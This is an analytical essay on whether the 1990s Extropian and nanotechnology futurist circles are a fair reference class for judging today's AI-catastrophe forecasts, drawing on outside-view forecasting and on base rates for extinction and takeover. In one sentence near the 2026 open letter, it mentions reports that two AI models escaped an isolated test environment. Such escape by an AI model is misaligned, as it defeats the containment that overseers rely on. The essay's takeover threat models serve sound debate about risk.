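# Are 1990s Futurist Communities a Fair Reference Class for Today's AI Risk Camps?

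## The 1990s futurists, today's AI risk camps and the idea of a reference class

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, two overlapping circles of enthusiasts, both centred in California, expected new technology to remake human life within a few decades. The Extropians, a libertarian movement with a magazine, an institute and a mailing list, looked forward to indefinite lifespans, human minds running on computers and machines more intelligent than their makers. The circle around the engineer K. Eric Drexler promoted molecular nanotechnology, a proposal for machines that would build objects atom by atom and could copy themselves. Most of the events that these people predicted by a given date have not happened. Some of them later helped to start the debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence, and sceptics argue that a group that was wrong about nanotechnology has no special claim to be believed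 about AI. Their opponents answer that AI exists and keeps improving, whereas nobody ever built Drexler's machines.

Both sides are arguing about a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new case that their outcomes help predict its outcome. Whether the 1990s communities are a fair one depends partly on who was in them.

### The Extropians

Max More, an Englishman who studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with a friend, T. O. Morrow. The first print run was 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait by an AI researcher who knew several Extropians. An email list followed in 1991, a conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. By 1997, when the magazine moved from paper to the website, it had several thousand subscribers.

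*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined extropy, a term meant as the opposite of entropy, as "the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". It presented Extropianism as one brand of transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to pass beyond the limits of human biology. Its politics set it apart from other brands. According to Goertzel, most Extropians wanted to abolish government or come close to it, and he thought "libertarian transhumanism" was a roughly accurate label for the whole creed.

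The Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993) included the roboticist Hans Moravec on "pigs in cyberspace", the programmer Hal Finney on protecting privacy with electronic cash, an article on nanocomputers and an essay by More on transforming oneself through technology. The movement was also interested in cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them, and in uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. More was the first person in Europe to sign up with the American cryonics firm Alcor.

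The movement was small. When McClellan visited Los Angeles for the *Observer*, the institute occupied an upstairs room in More's apartment and was barely covering its costs. In *The Tomorrow People* (1995), he counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the mailing list, which he took to be the movement's real meeting place. The list and its offshoots drew thousands of subscribers over the following years, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, but most people who considered themselves Extropians never met another one.

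McClellan found much to laugh at, including a special handshake and a plan to hold a party at the far edge of the universe. He also reported that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas. More's defense of the movement's method is relevant to the comparison with AI. He told McClellan that nothing in the magazine required new physics and that Extropians simply followed a chain of reasoning much further than most people were prepared to.

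The Extropians mostly did not predict catastrophe. Max More accused environmentalists of exaggerating disaster, and his followers planned a news programme that would report only advances. They did not always see even the end of humanity as bad. Asked in 1993 about the social effects of advanced robots, Moravec replied that what people did was largely irrelevant because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". The Extropians are a good sample of people who forecast fast and radical change, but a rather poor sample of people who warned of catastrophe.

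### Drexler and the Foresight Institute

Warnings were more common in the nanotechnology circle. Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", microscopic robots that would make almost anything the laws of nature allow by positioning atoms one by one. That same year, he and Chris Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto to prepare the public for the consequences. *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999), MIT Technology Review's profile of Drexler, describes promised benefits ranging from curing disease to ending poverty and pollution, all within a few decades. Drexler also warned that the same machines could be used as weapons of mass destruction.

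The best-known danger was "gray goo", a runaway swarm of self-copying machines that would destroy the living world. The Foresight Institute's own history, *Part I*, concedes that this picture put many scientists off, because they did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible or expected to produce medical miracles they could not see how to build. Drexler later dropped the swarms in favour of a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven. He had also proposed precautions similar to those now proposed in AI policy, including sealed laboratories for risky experiments and development by a large, open consortium, so that no country would suspect another of a secret weapons programme.

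Foresight had more contact with working scientists than the Extropians did. Its first conference, in October 1989, had 150 invited participants, and the Foresight Institute's *1989*, a retrospective on the event, lists researchers from MIT, IBM, Bell Labs, DuPont and the University of Tokyo. Participants heard about nanometre-scale transistors and a newly designed protein, as well as how to control self-replicating systems and whether society would be wise enough to use them. Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate in physics, gave the keynote at the November 1998 conference, where more than 120 of roughly 300 registrants came from academic or government laboratories.

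Attendance did not mean agreement. *Waiting for Breakthroughs* (Stix, 1996), an article in *Scientific American*, had already contrasted the "nanoists'" prophecy of abundance with the doubts of researchers who worked at that scale. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides told MIT Technology Review that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as real expertise grew. Computer scientists liked the assembler more than chemists and physicists did. Foresight's links with cryonics also hurt its standing. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, sat on the boards of both Foresight and the cryonics organization Alcor, and Drexler advised Alcor on science.

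### From the mailing lists to the Singularity Institute

Part of today's AI risk movement descends directly from these circles. Its founders took up the idea of a singularity, a predicted point at which machines smarter than people make change too fast to foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a nineteen-year-old Extropian, thought the Extropians list produced too much talk and too little action. Yudkowsky (1999), in an April announcement titled *LIST*, invited people with "time, brains, influence, or money" to join a new Singularitarian list, and named the Extropians list as its "original parent". The new list's stated aim was to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. A second list, SL4, opened in February 2000, and that July Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The founders meant to build a friendly, self-improving AI themselves.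 In 2001 the Foresight Institute's blog carried Yudkowsky's notice that the Singularity Institute could take tax-deductible donations, with a reminder about a singularity group at that weekend's Foresight gathering. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates Yudkowsky's realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. Yudkowsky started the discussion site LessWrong in 2009, and in 2013 the institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

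### Today's camps

Yudkowsky now belongs to the camp that expects AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, and that wants governments to halt its development. A second camp, many of whose members work at AI companies, regards catastrophe as a serious risk that safety research, testing and regulation can reduce to a tolerable level. Accelerationists want AI to advance faster, and fear delay and regulation more than AI itself. Others see AI as a normal technology, as electricity was. They think it may transform society, but only as fast as people and institutions adapt, and that familiar kinds of policy can deal with its harms.

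"AI catastrophe" here means human extinction or permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. The camps differ over how likely that is, and the 1990s record does not apply equally to all of them. The Extropians of 1995 look more like today's accelerationists, in politics and temperament, than like anyone calling for a halt. Anyone who discounts a view because it descends from the Extropians therefore has to discount some of the optimism about AI as well as the alarm.

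### The outside view

The method behind the sceptics' argument has a respectable origin in psychology. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, persuaded officials in Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgement and decision making. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he put together a team to write the textbook, and that after a year of Friday meetings it had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. He asked everyone to write down privately how long the full draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

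Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert whose own estimate lay inside that range, how other teams had fared when they built a curriculum from scratch. Fox said that around 40 per cent had never finished. Of the rest, he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took another eight years to finish the book. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

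The team's two-year estimate was an inside view, a forecast based on the details and causes of the case itself, which here were the outline, the chapters already written and the pace so far. Fox's recollections supplied the outside view, a forecast based on the outcomes of similar past cases, setting aside the details of the present one. The other curriculum teams were the reference class. The 40 per cent is a base rate, the share of cases in a reference class that turned out a given way. Fox knew about these outcomes before he wrote down his estimate but did not use them. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) found that decision makers in general also tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

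Kahneman treated a base rate as a starting point that facts about the case then adjust, and he called the accuracy of Fox's figures in this instance a fluke. Someone guessing a woman's height, knowing only that she lives in New York, should start with the average for women in the city, and should guess higher on learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team. On this account, a sceptic who cites the 1990s record has proposed a starting point and still has to examine the facts about AI.

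The procedure also assumes a well-chosen class. Kahneman (2007), in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, a talk to technology executives and scientists, acknowledged that choosing the class is often difficult and said the curriculum case was an easy one. Fox was comparing teams that had the same job and had reached the same stage of it, and he knew how they had ended. Futurism has no such obvious class. One person might count communities and find only a handful, several of which shared the same people. Another might count technologies that somebody expected to transform the world, which would include the internet as well as the assembler. A third might count warnings of human extinction, all of which have failed so far, though nobody could count them if one had come true. Each choice gives a different base rate. Another difference is that Kahneman's team was forecasting its own work,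 while most of the Extropians were forecasting what other people would invent.

### What "fair" could mean

People who call the comparison fair mean different things by it. Some mean that the groups share members, vocabulary, meeting places and a taste for very large claims. Others mean that the groups form beliefs in the same way. If today's forecasts of catastrophe also rest on long chains of reasoning that few outsiders have tested, then the old mistakes reveal a weakness in the method, whoever uses it. The claim may also be that the accuracy of the 1990s forecasts predicts the accuracy of today's, so anyone who learns how the earlier ones turned out should change their estimate of AI risk.

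A comparison can hold in one of these senses and fail in another. Two groups with no members in common may trust the same unreliable kind of argument. One group may keep its members and jargon for thirty years while its evidence improves greatly. Even an unchanged method can become more accurate when conditions change, as when someone who forecasts rain every morning is right more often once the wet season starts. Only the predictive sense bears directly on how worried to be. Likeness and shared method matter as evidence of whether the old record will predict the new one.

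It also matters which claims the track record covers. A forecast about a new technology can contain four: that the technology is feasible, that it will arrive by a certain time, that it will change the world by a certain amount, and that it will end in catastrophe. For nanotechnology, the claims were roughly that assemblers can exist, would arrive within a few decades, would abolish scarcity and disease, and might destroy the living world. For AI, the matching claims are about machines that surpass people at nearly all intellectual work.

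The futurists saw part of this distinction. According to Foresight's history, Drexler was confident about what engineering could eventually achieve but admitted that nobody could predict "how, when, and at what cost". In September 1998, members of the Extropians list debated the singularity at length, and Finney (1998) argued that growing computer power might speed up progress. The debate left the economist Robin Hanson exasperated. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician most closely associated with the term "singularity", turned out to mean little more by it than that big changes would follow superhuman intelligence. Hanson wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast these changes would come, but would not elaborate on them or defend them. He thought the same of Drexler, who had written at length about nanotechnology but, as far as Hanson knew, had shared his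 views on its timing only in private.

A missed date counts directly against a claim about timing. It counts less against feasibility, because a machine that didn't appear by 2010 may still appear by 2100, though enough missed dates should raise doubts about feasibility too. Claims about catastrophe are even harder to judge. Nobody built an assembler, so we can't tell from the nanotechnology record whether one would have led to disaster.

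## The case that the comparison is fair and should lower estimates of AI risk

A sceptic about AI catastrophe does not have to show that superhuman AI is impossible, or find the mistake in anyone's theory of how it would behave. The sceptic can argue from the record of the people who make such forecasts. In its strongest form the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Small groups of clever, technically minded people have repeatedly forecast that a coming technology would transform or ruin the world within a few decades.
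2. Where enough time has passed to check, nearly all of these forecasts have failed.
3. Today's forecasts of AI catastrophe come from the same kind of group, by the same kind of reasoning.
4. When a new case belongs to a class of past cases, an estimate should start from the base rate of that class.
5. The probability of AI catastrophe should therefore start low, and it should rise only on evidence that the failed forecasts lacked.

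If the argument only set a low prior (the probability assigned before counting a given piece of evidence), believers could accept it and still make their usual case for worrying about AI. But it also requires them to do something harder, which is to produce a kind of evidence that the Extropians and Drexler's circle could not have produced in 1995.

### An early version on LessWrong

The argument appeared early on LessWrong itself, in the post *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* (taw, 2010). taw wondered why people who prized careful reasoning believed in cryonics and the singularity. By taw's reckoning, promises of eternal or very long life, beliefs in almost omnipotent beings, and beliefs in the coming of a new world, "be it good or evil", all had a success rate of zero. Predictions that depended on technology nobody was close to having had a success rate that was above zero but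 "ridiculously tiny". taw therefore gave cryonics and the singularity very low odds.

Readers who disagreed could look for a convincing reference class in which such things usually came true, though taw doubted they would find one. Or they could explain why the outside view fails badly in this area and how people can still predict it reliably.

taw accepted that highly unusual things happen. The claim, as taw developed it in the discussion below the post, was that people rarely foresee them, however inevitable they look afterwards. The example was the fall of the Soviet Union. Another commenter objected that acquaintances in the intelligence services had expected it in the late 1980s, but when Robin Hanson asked whether anyone had documented those forecasts, the commenter answered "probably not". The exchange rather helps taw, since forecasts that people remember making tend to look better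 than forecasts they wrote down.

taw had more trouble with the industrial revolution, which did bring a new world. taw replied that those changes were slow and added up over time, whereas the singularity is supposed to arrive suddenly. That keeps the success rate at zero, but only by narrowing the class after somebody had found a counterexample. It also narrows what the class can be used against. People could lose control of AI gradually over several decades, and if the loss were permanent it would still be an AI catastrophe.

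### From "possible" to "soon"

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, tries to explain why forecasts of ruin keep coming. He dates popular fear of technological doom to the end of the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly through attacks from the air. By Landau-Taylor's figures, the Second World War killed around seven per cent of Europe's people, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War. Later generations feared worldwide nuclear fallout, starvation through overpopulation, the exhaustion of resources, pollution, nuclear winter, a planet too hot for human life and, most recently, AI.

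In Landau-Taylor's account, each popular fear begins with respectable speculation. Somebody describes a process that would destroy civilisation if taken to its extreme, and the logic is usually sound. For example, enough radioactive cobalt spread over the whole Earth would kill everyone outside a shelter. Some of the same intellectuals then try to engage the public with a vivid scenario of how the disaster could happen within a decade or two. The scenario rests on looser assumptions, which careful authors label as assumptions, but activists, journalists and novelists repeat it without the labels. The public waits about twenty or thirty years for the apocalypse, and then most people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

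Landau-Taylor thinks the reasoning fails when it moves from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". People imagined machines supplanting humanity before the electronic computer existed, so he sees nothing new in the idea that superhuman AI would be dangerous. He argues that Yudkowsky and those influenced by him added intellectual authority for the claim that such AI is close. He complains that this claim rests on models full of convenient assumptions. He cites a 2020 analysis by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which simplified the problem by assuming a path to transformative AI that she admitted was "relatively unrealistic". He also cites a scenario published in 2025, *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* later included a note explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year and that the median forecasts ran from 2028 to 2032. Yudkowsky avoids giving dates. Landau-Taylor grants that such caution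 is scrupulous, but points out that it also protects forecasters from ever being publicly wrong.

Neither example shows that the dates are too early. A simplified model can err in either direction, and anyone will soon be able to check a median of 2032. Landau-Taylor's complaint is a better reason to distrust confident timing than to expect a late date.

Critics of nanotechnology had made much the same complaint two decades before. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, attacked speculative ethics about the subject. The physicist Richard Jones described the central charge in Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*: writers began with "if" molecular nanotechnology is possible and slid into "then", treating remote consequences as present concerns. Nordmann also thought that ethical attention was scarce and should go to developments already under way. He was not estimating probabilities. Still, this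 is some of the best support for the claim that the two movements reason alike, because Nordmann was criticising the nanotechnology literature itself, and Landau-Taylor found the same gap in writing about AI.

Landau-Taylor's essay gives less direct support to the comparison with the 1990s. Most of his examples are widespread public fears. He mentions gray goo once, in a list of niche scenarios that never caused much anxiety, and he doesn't mention the Extropians. The 1990s communities resemble the small circles where, in his account, apocalyptic fears begin, but most of what he says about vivid stories and public boredom is about other movements.

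He also does not say that AI is safe. He writes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately from the trend. He accepts that technology's power to destroy has grown since 1918, but says this does not settle whether to fear a disaster in five years, fifty or five hundred. He demands an argument with no critical step missing.

### Why detailed arguments may not help

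Believers say they have such an argument and invite the sceptic to examine it. The sceptic answers that the earlier groups also had detailed arguments and explained why their own case was different.

The programmer Dan Luu, who graded the old predictions of well-known futurists, found two especially clear examples of this. In his 1997 book *Visions*, the physicist Michio Kaku wrote that most earlier forecasts had failed because they reflected one person's narrow viewpoint. Kaku had interviewed more than 150 scientists, and he dismissed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions as "preposterous". Luu scored the part of *Visions* that he read at 3 per cent. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who campaigned for space colonies, spent more pages on his predecessors' mistakes than any other futurist in the sample. He concluded that they had underestimated spaceflight, so he predicted many space colonies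 by about 2010. Luu could check only a few of O'Neill's predictions, and all of those were wrong.

These are one reader's grades, but they show why "we have learned from the people who failed" is weak reassurance. Kaku and O'Neill both believed they had learned this way, yet O'Neill's diagnosis led him into a new mistake.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski took the thought further in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on Idle Words. He imagined robed visitors who come to the door announcing that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour's conversation their case seems ironclad, yet they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in the listener's experience suggests a cult. Cegłowski thought the arguments for AI risk were poor anyway, but he meant the parable to sway even someone who finds them convincing. He distrusted people who reach startling conclusions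 through "a long chain of abstract reasoning", which is close to how More had described the Extropians' method.

As the parable illustrates, a persuasive argument raises the probability of a claim only if true claims come with persuasive arguments more often than false ones do. Someone who finds arguments for false claims just as persuasive learns nothing from being persuaded. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander described noticing this problem in himself when he read unorthodox histories of the ancient world. One writer traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and each theory seemed practically proven, though they could not all be right. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would go along with the professors of archaeology.

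*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, conceded that most people who expected the world to change radically had been wrong, but held that good arguments, once heard, matter more than whether the people making them look like cranks. Alexander's experience shows that this fails for listeners who cannot tell good arguments from bad ones, which on superhuman AI may be most listeners.

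But his solution does not clearly favour the sceptic, because it requires laypeople to follow the established experts, and some of the established experts in AI are giving the warnings. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and the letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Signing it did not commit anyone to a forecast of extinction, but it is hard to put the signatories in the same category as a society run from an upstairs room in More's apartment.

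A sceptic can answer that the old beliefs are unchanged and are now held in more prestigious institutions. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, links the present promise that technology will free people from their bodies to Hans Moravec and Kurzweil. But it is mainly optimists who make that promise, so the link is weaker evidence against people who warn of catastrophe.

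Luu's results also complicate the claim that forecasters in general do badly. Some did relatively well, including the software engineer Steve Yegge and the early leadership of Microsoft. They knew their field deeply, and accurate forecasters tended to learn from their errors. Luu picked these successes from memory, so they are a poor sample. But if the pattern is real, a forecaster's knowledge of the subject matters more than whether the forecast sounds futuristic, and two groups are of the same kind only if their knowledge is similarly thin.

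### Did the sceptic choose the class to get the answer?

Someone who wants a low estimate of AI risk can pick a reference class that gives one. LessWrong readers call this method "reference class tennis". A commenter on Richard Hanania's website mocked it by using it to get a high estimate. The commenter argued that early human species gave rise to a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, and that the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, so the base rate for catastrophe is about 100 per cent.

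The sceptic's best reply is to use several reference classes. The claim that AI will cause a catastrophe belongs with promises of a new world, forecasts that depend on technology not yet built, and predictions of doom. If all three classes have poor records, it hardly matters which one the sceptic uses.

But the classes overlap, which weakens the reply. One failed forecast of disaster from nanotechnology counts in all of them, so they agree partly because they count the same failures. taw conceded this in the LessWrong discussion, writing that samples are almost never close to independent and that exact numbers are very hard to work out. taw had also listed no cases behind the percentages, and one commenter asked for a proper dataset of old technological forecasts and their outcomes.

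The records are also poor in different ways. Among predictions of doom, Baldwin's and the biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s were fairly tested and failed. No large nuclear war has happened, so nobody knows whether the forecasts of its effects were right. On pollution, Landau-Taylor himself reports that rich countries ordered factories to clean up and that industry replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A warning that leads people to remove a danger should not count as a false alarm. The list is shorter without such cases, but none of the apocalypses predicted on it has happened.

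Some forecasts about unbuilt technology come true, though graders disagree about how bad the overall record is. Luu's scores for professional futurists range from about 3 to 10 per cent where there was enough to score. A review on the blog Cold Takes, which covered the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke among others, was more favourable: "They weren't infallible oracles, but they weren't blindly casting about either." It also noted that no clear benchmark separates a fine record from a bad one. Most of the graded predictions concerned much smaller events than human extinction, so the scores can't be used as probabilities of it. But even Luu's harsh scores would be alarming as such probabilities, and they do not support rounding the risk down to zero.

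Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) tested the reply numerically in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He collected several reference classes to which the arrival of superhuman AI might belong and worked out what each implied. The table gives the rates he used as priors for human extinction over fifty years. He called the exercise rough, and many of the inputs are his own judgements.

| Reference class | Weighted average | Range | A reason to doubt the class |
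|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% | AI could pursue goals, which an asteroid cannot |
| Harm from existing AI systems | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% | It means extrapolating from ordinary incidents to eight billion deaths |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | almost 0 to 58.5% | A faulty car is very unlike an AI with the wrong goals |
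| Past inventions that looked threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% | Somebody has to decide which inventions looked threatening |
| Species facing a much more intelligent newcomer | 6.7% | 0 to 67% | Animals may die out for reasons that do not apply to AI |

As the row on past inventions shows, the fact that no invention has caused human extinction settles little about the risk from the next one. Freitas-Groff used a standard starting assumption under which, after *n* threatening inventions without an extinction, the next has a 0.5/(*n* + 1) probability of causing one. That is about 6 per cent after seven inventions and about 0.6 per cent after eighty. Someone who counts "weapons" as one invention will therefore get a much higher figure from the same history than someone who counts every weapon separately.

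Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and got priors for AI-caused extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. This partly favours the sceptics, because most of the classes do not support the view that doom is more likely than not. But the top of the range is more than 1,600 times the bottom, and 1 in 6 is not a low probability of human extinction. Extinction is also only one form of AI catastrophe. Freitas-Groff's prior for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control was higher, between 5 and 60 per cent, and he thought the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment should lie between his two ranges.

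He did not think the choice of classes was a reason to give up. Some classes are more plausible than others, he argued, and comparing them shows which one a high or low estimate depends on. In his own figures, people who think of AI as a new species should worry much more than people who think of it as another known threat. The sceptic's classes agree partly because the sceptic left out the new-species class.

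### Dismissing the risk or demanding more evidence

The argument can support a strong or a modest conclusion, and sceptics do not always say which they mean. The strong one is that AI catastrophe is so improbable that nobody needs to examine the case for it. The modest one is that the estimate of risk should start low and that believers should provide more evidence than the earlier groups did.

taw came close to the strong conclusion. To reach it, a sceptic needs a base rate very near zero, a close match between AI and the earlier cases, and confidence that nothing about AI itself could outweigh them. The spread in Freitas-Groff's figures undermines the first of these, and the 2026 letter strains the second. There is also a gap in the logic. A long run of false alarms can make the next alarm worthless as evidence, but it does not make the danger any less likely than it would have been if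 nobody had raised the alarm. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post on how to answer people who dismiss AI worriers as "doomsday prophets", accepts that the induction from past failures is technically valid and calls it weak. That seems about right as a verdict on the strong version.

The modest conclusion, which Landau-Taylor draws, holds up much better. It is that believers should defend every step of their argument: that machines can surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, that this will happen soon, that the machines would act against human interests, and that people would be unable to stop them. The record of the 1990s is most relevant to the second step, because the old forecasts were most plainly wrong about timing. Someone who accepts the modest conclusion can still be quite worried if the evidence for the other steps is good.

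The sceptic also has to say in advance what evidence would be enough, to keep the modest conclusion from turning into the strong one. No argument can make an unprecedented event look familiar, so a demand for "a full argument" can become one that nobody could meet before the catastrophe itself.

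## The case that the comparison proves little

Critics of the comparison can accept that most of Drexler's and the Extropians' forecasts failed and still deny that those failures are much evidence about AI. Some think facts about AI should outweigh any resemblance to the past. Others point out that people have ignored real dangers as well as feared imaginary ones. Still others hold that AI catastrophe has no proper reference class. If so, no reference class can justify a sceptic's low estimate or a pessimist's high one.

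### Homework, Christmas shopping and self-improving AI

Shortly before the post about cryonics and the singularity, taw (2009) argued more generally, in the LessWrong discussion *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, that even a fairly poor outside view beats the best inside view anyone is likely to produce, because people analyse details so badly.

*"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) revisits the experiments that earned the outside view its good reputation. In one, people who described exactly when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. In another, Japanese students who expected to finish an essay ten days early finished it one day early. When asked about similar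 tasks in the past, they said they had finished those one day early too. They would have predicted better by relying on those past tasks and ignoring their plans for this essay.

Yudkowsky compared forecasting a student's next essay from past ones to drawing another ball from a barrel after drawing a great many. Roughly the same causes produced all the many past essays, and the next one differs from them no more than they differ from one another. A forecaster can still draw an analogy to a case outside the range of the old ones, but the experiments on students don't support that analogy. He thought taw's argument was closer to the analogies of Greek philosophers. An earlier post, *The Outside View's Domain*, had quoted the passage in Plato's *Phaedo* where Socrates argues that because waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, the living must come from the dead, and so the souls of the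 dead must exist in Hades.

The two 1990s communities fail Yudkowsky's test as a reference class for AI because today's AI industry differs from both far more than they differed from each other. They shared members, a decade and a coastline. taw's much wider class, beliefs in the coming of a new world, meets the similarity part of the test fairly easily, because its members vary so much that almost anything would fit. But nobody has reason to think the same causes made all those beliefs fail. The students' case does apply to one kind of AI forecaster. It used each student's own record, so someone whose predicted dates for the singularity have already passed is in much the same position as the student who promises to finish early this time.

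Outside views of AI also differ, and some are alarming. Hanson treated the appearance of animal brains, human hunters, farming and industry as successive jumps in the growth rate. Brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of hunters every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles in about 15 years. He extrapolated that the next jump would bring a doubling time of one or two weeks. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a reference class, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the start of human design, and would conclude that people who expect things to go on as before will look foolish. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it fit their reference class.

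Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes and make only weak, vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself far beyond its rivals. When another reader summarised this approach in the 2009 discussion, taw asked for evidence that it did better than chance. Hanson was also sceptical, and wanted a list of past controversies showing what each style of reasoning had predicted and who turned out to be right. The request was reasonable. Vague predictions are hard to score, and Yudkowsky's present warning of human extinction is more specific than the predictions he favoured, leaving only the date vague.

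Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who had once urged people to use the outside view more, came to think the term did harm. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists the things he had heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to expert surveys, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when transformative AI would arrive appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved an actual reference class, while the rest gained scientific credibility by sharing the name.

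Kokotajlo thought every method on his lists was sometimes appropriate, and asked only that people say which one they were using. That would help in arguments about the 1990s, because a person who says that AI risk "sounds like the Extropians" may have a set of past forecasts in mind or may just find the idea weird. A critical reviewer replied that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", but nobody proposes giving those up. Another reader found the old labels useful for separating arguments about patterns from arguments about mechanisms.

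In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson denied that he was trying to end the conversation, since he had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than almost anyone. He saw no sharp line between inside and outside views. He wrote that every forecast relies on abstractions and that what matters is how well grounded they are. He asked what Yudkowsky's abstractions, "intelligence" and "self-improving", left out, and how other people had fared when predicting with them. A sceptic can ask these questions without mentioning the Extropians.

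Another commenter cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, which found that simple models generally beat the experts. Experts who explained everything by one big theory did particularly badly. Political crises differ widely, and understanding the Soviet Union's instability gave real insight into what might happen to it, yet such insights did not improve the experts' forecasts on average. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had built the successful models after the event, and he blamed the experts' poor incentives. But if the finding is sound, it is a problem for him, because knowledge of causes can then fail to help even where past cases differ widely.

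A sceptic can also deny that AI falls outside the range of earlier technologies. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, rejects the idea that AI is unlike any technology before it. If AI is like the great advances of the past two hundred years, it is reassuring that they did not bring widespread job losses or social instability, though this is less reassuring about extinction than about jobs. The argument also depends on a claim about what AI is like, so a sceptic who makes it has accepted a debate about the details of the technology.

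One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay avoided the question of what AI resembles by classifying the people who think about it, as human beings reasoning about matters on which everyday life gives them no clear feedback. Famous and clever people had said absurd and contradictory things about the singularity, often with great confidence, and the commenter excluded neither Yudkowsky nor himself. This version of the sceptic's argument survives the objection that AI is new, because even if AI is unlike any earlier technology, people may still go wrong about it in the same way they went wrong about assemblers. The commenter's remedy was better feedback and a large, varied community of researchers. Yudkowsky answered that without feedback a large community can't tell when one of its members has made progress, so he and the commenter agreed on the importance of feedback.

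### False alarms and ignored warnings

Anyone can answer a list of failed alarms with a list of ignored dangers, such as tobacco and lead in petrol, which both did enormous harm before people worried enough about them. A single failed alarm adds almost no information, because everyone already knew that some alarms are false, and an advocate who looks for more will find plenty whatever the true proportion. To draw a conclusion about AI from such a list, the sceptic has to show that people raise false alarms more often than they overlook real dangers.

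People who warn about AI have to meet the same standard. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't show that superhuman AI is possible, just as a false alarm about overpopulation doesn't show that AI is safe.

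Environmental and health regulators have at least tried to count correct warnings and false alarms. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) consists mostly of cases in which governments failed to act on a warning, including leaded petrol and mercury poisoning in Minamata, Japan. The first volume, published in 2001, contained no false alarms. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples but received no suitable ones.

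For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to collect 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. The four that passed were the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. The danger was real in about a third of the 88 cases, and the evidence was still unsettled in another third. Acid rain was one of the real dangers. Several writers had claimed that it posed little or no threat to American forests, but a federal research programme reported in 1996 that it had harmed spruce and fir forests high in the eastern mountains.

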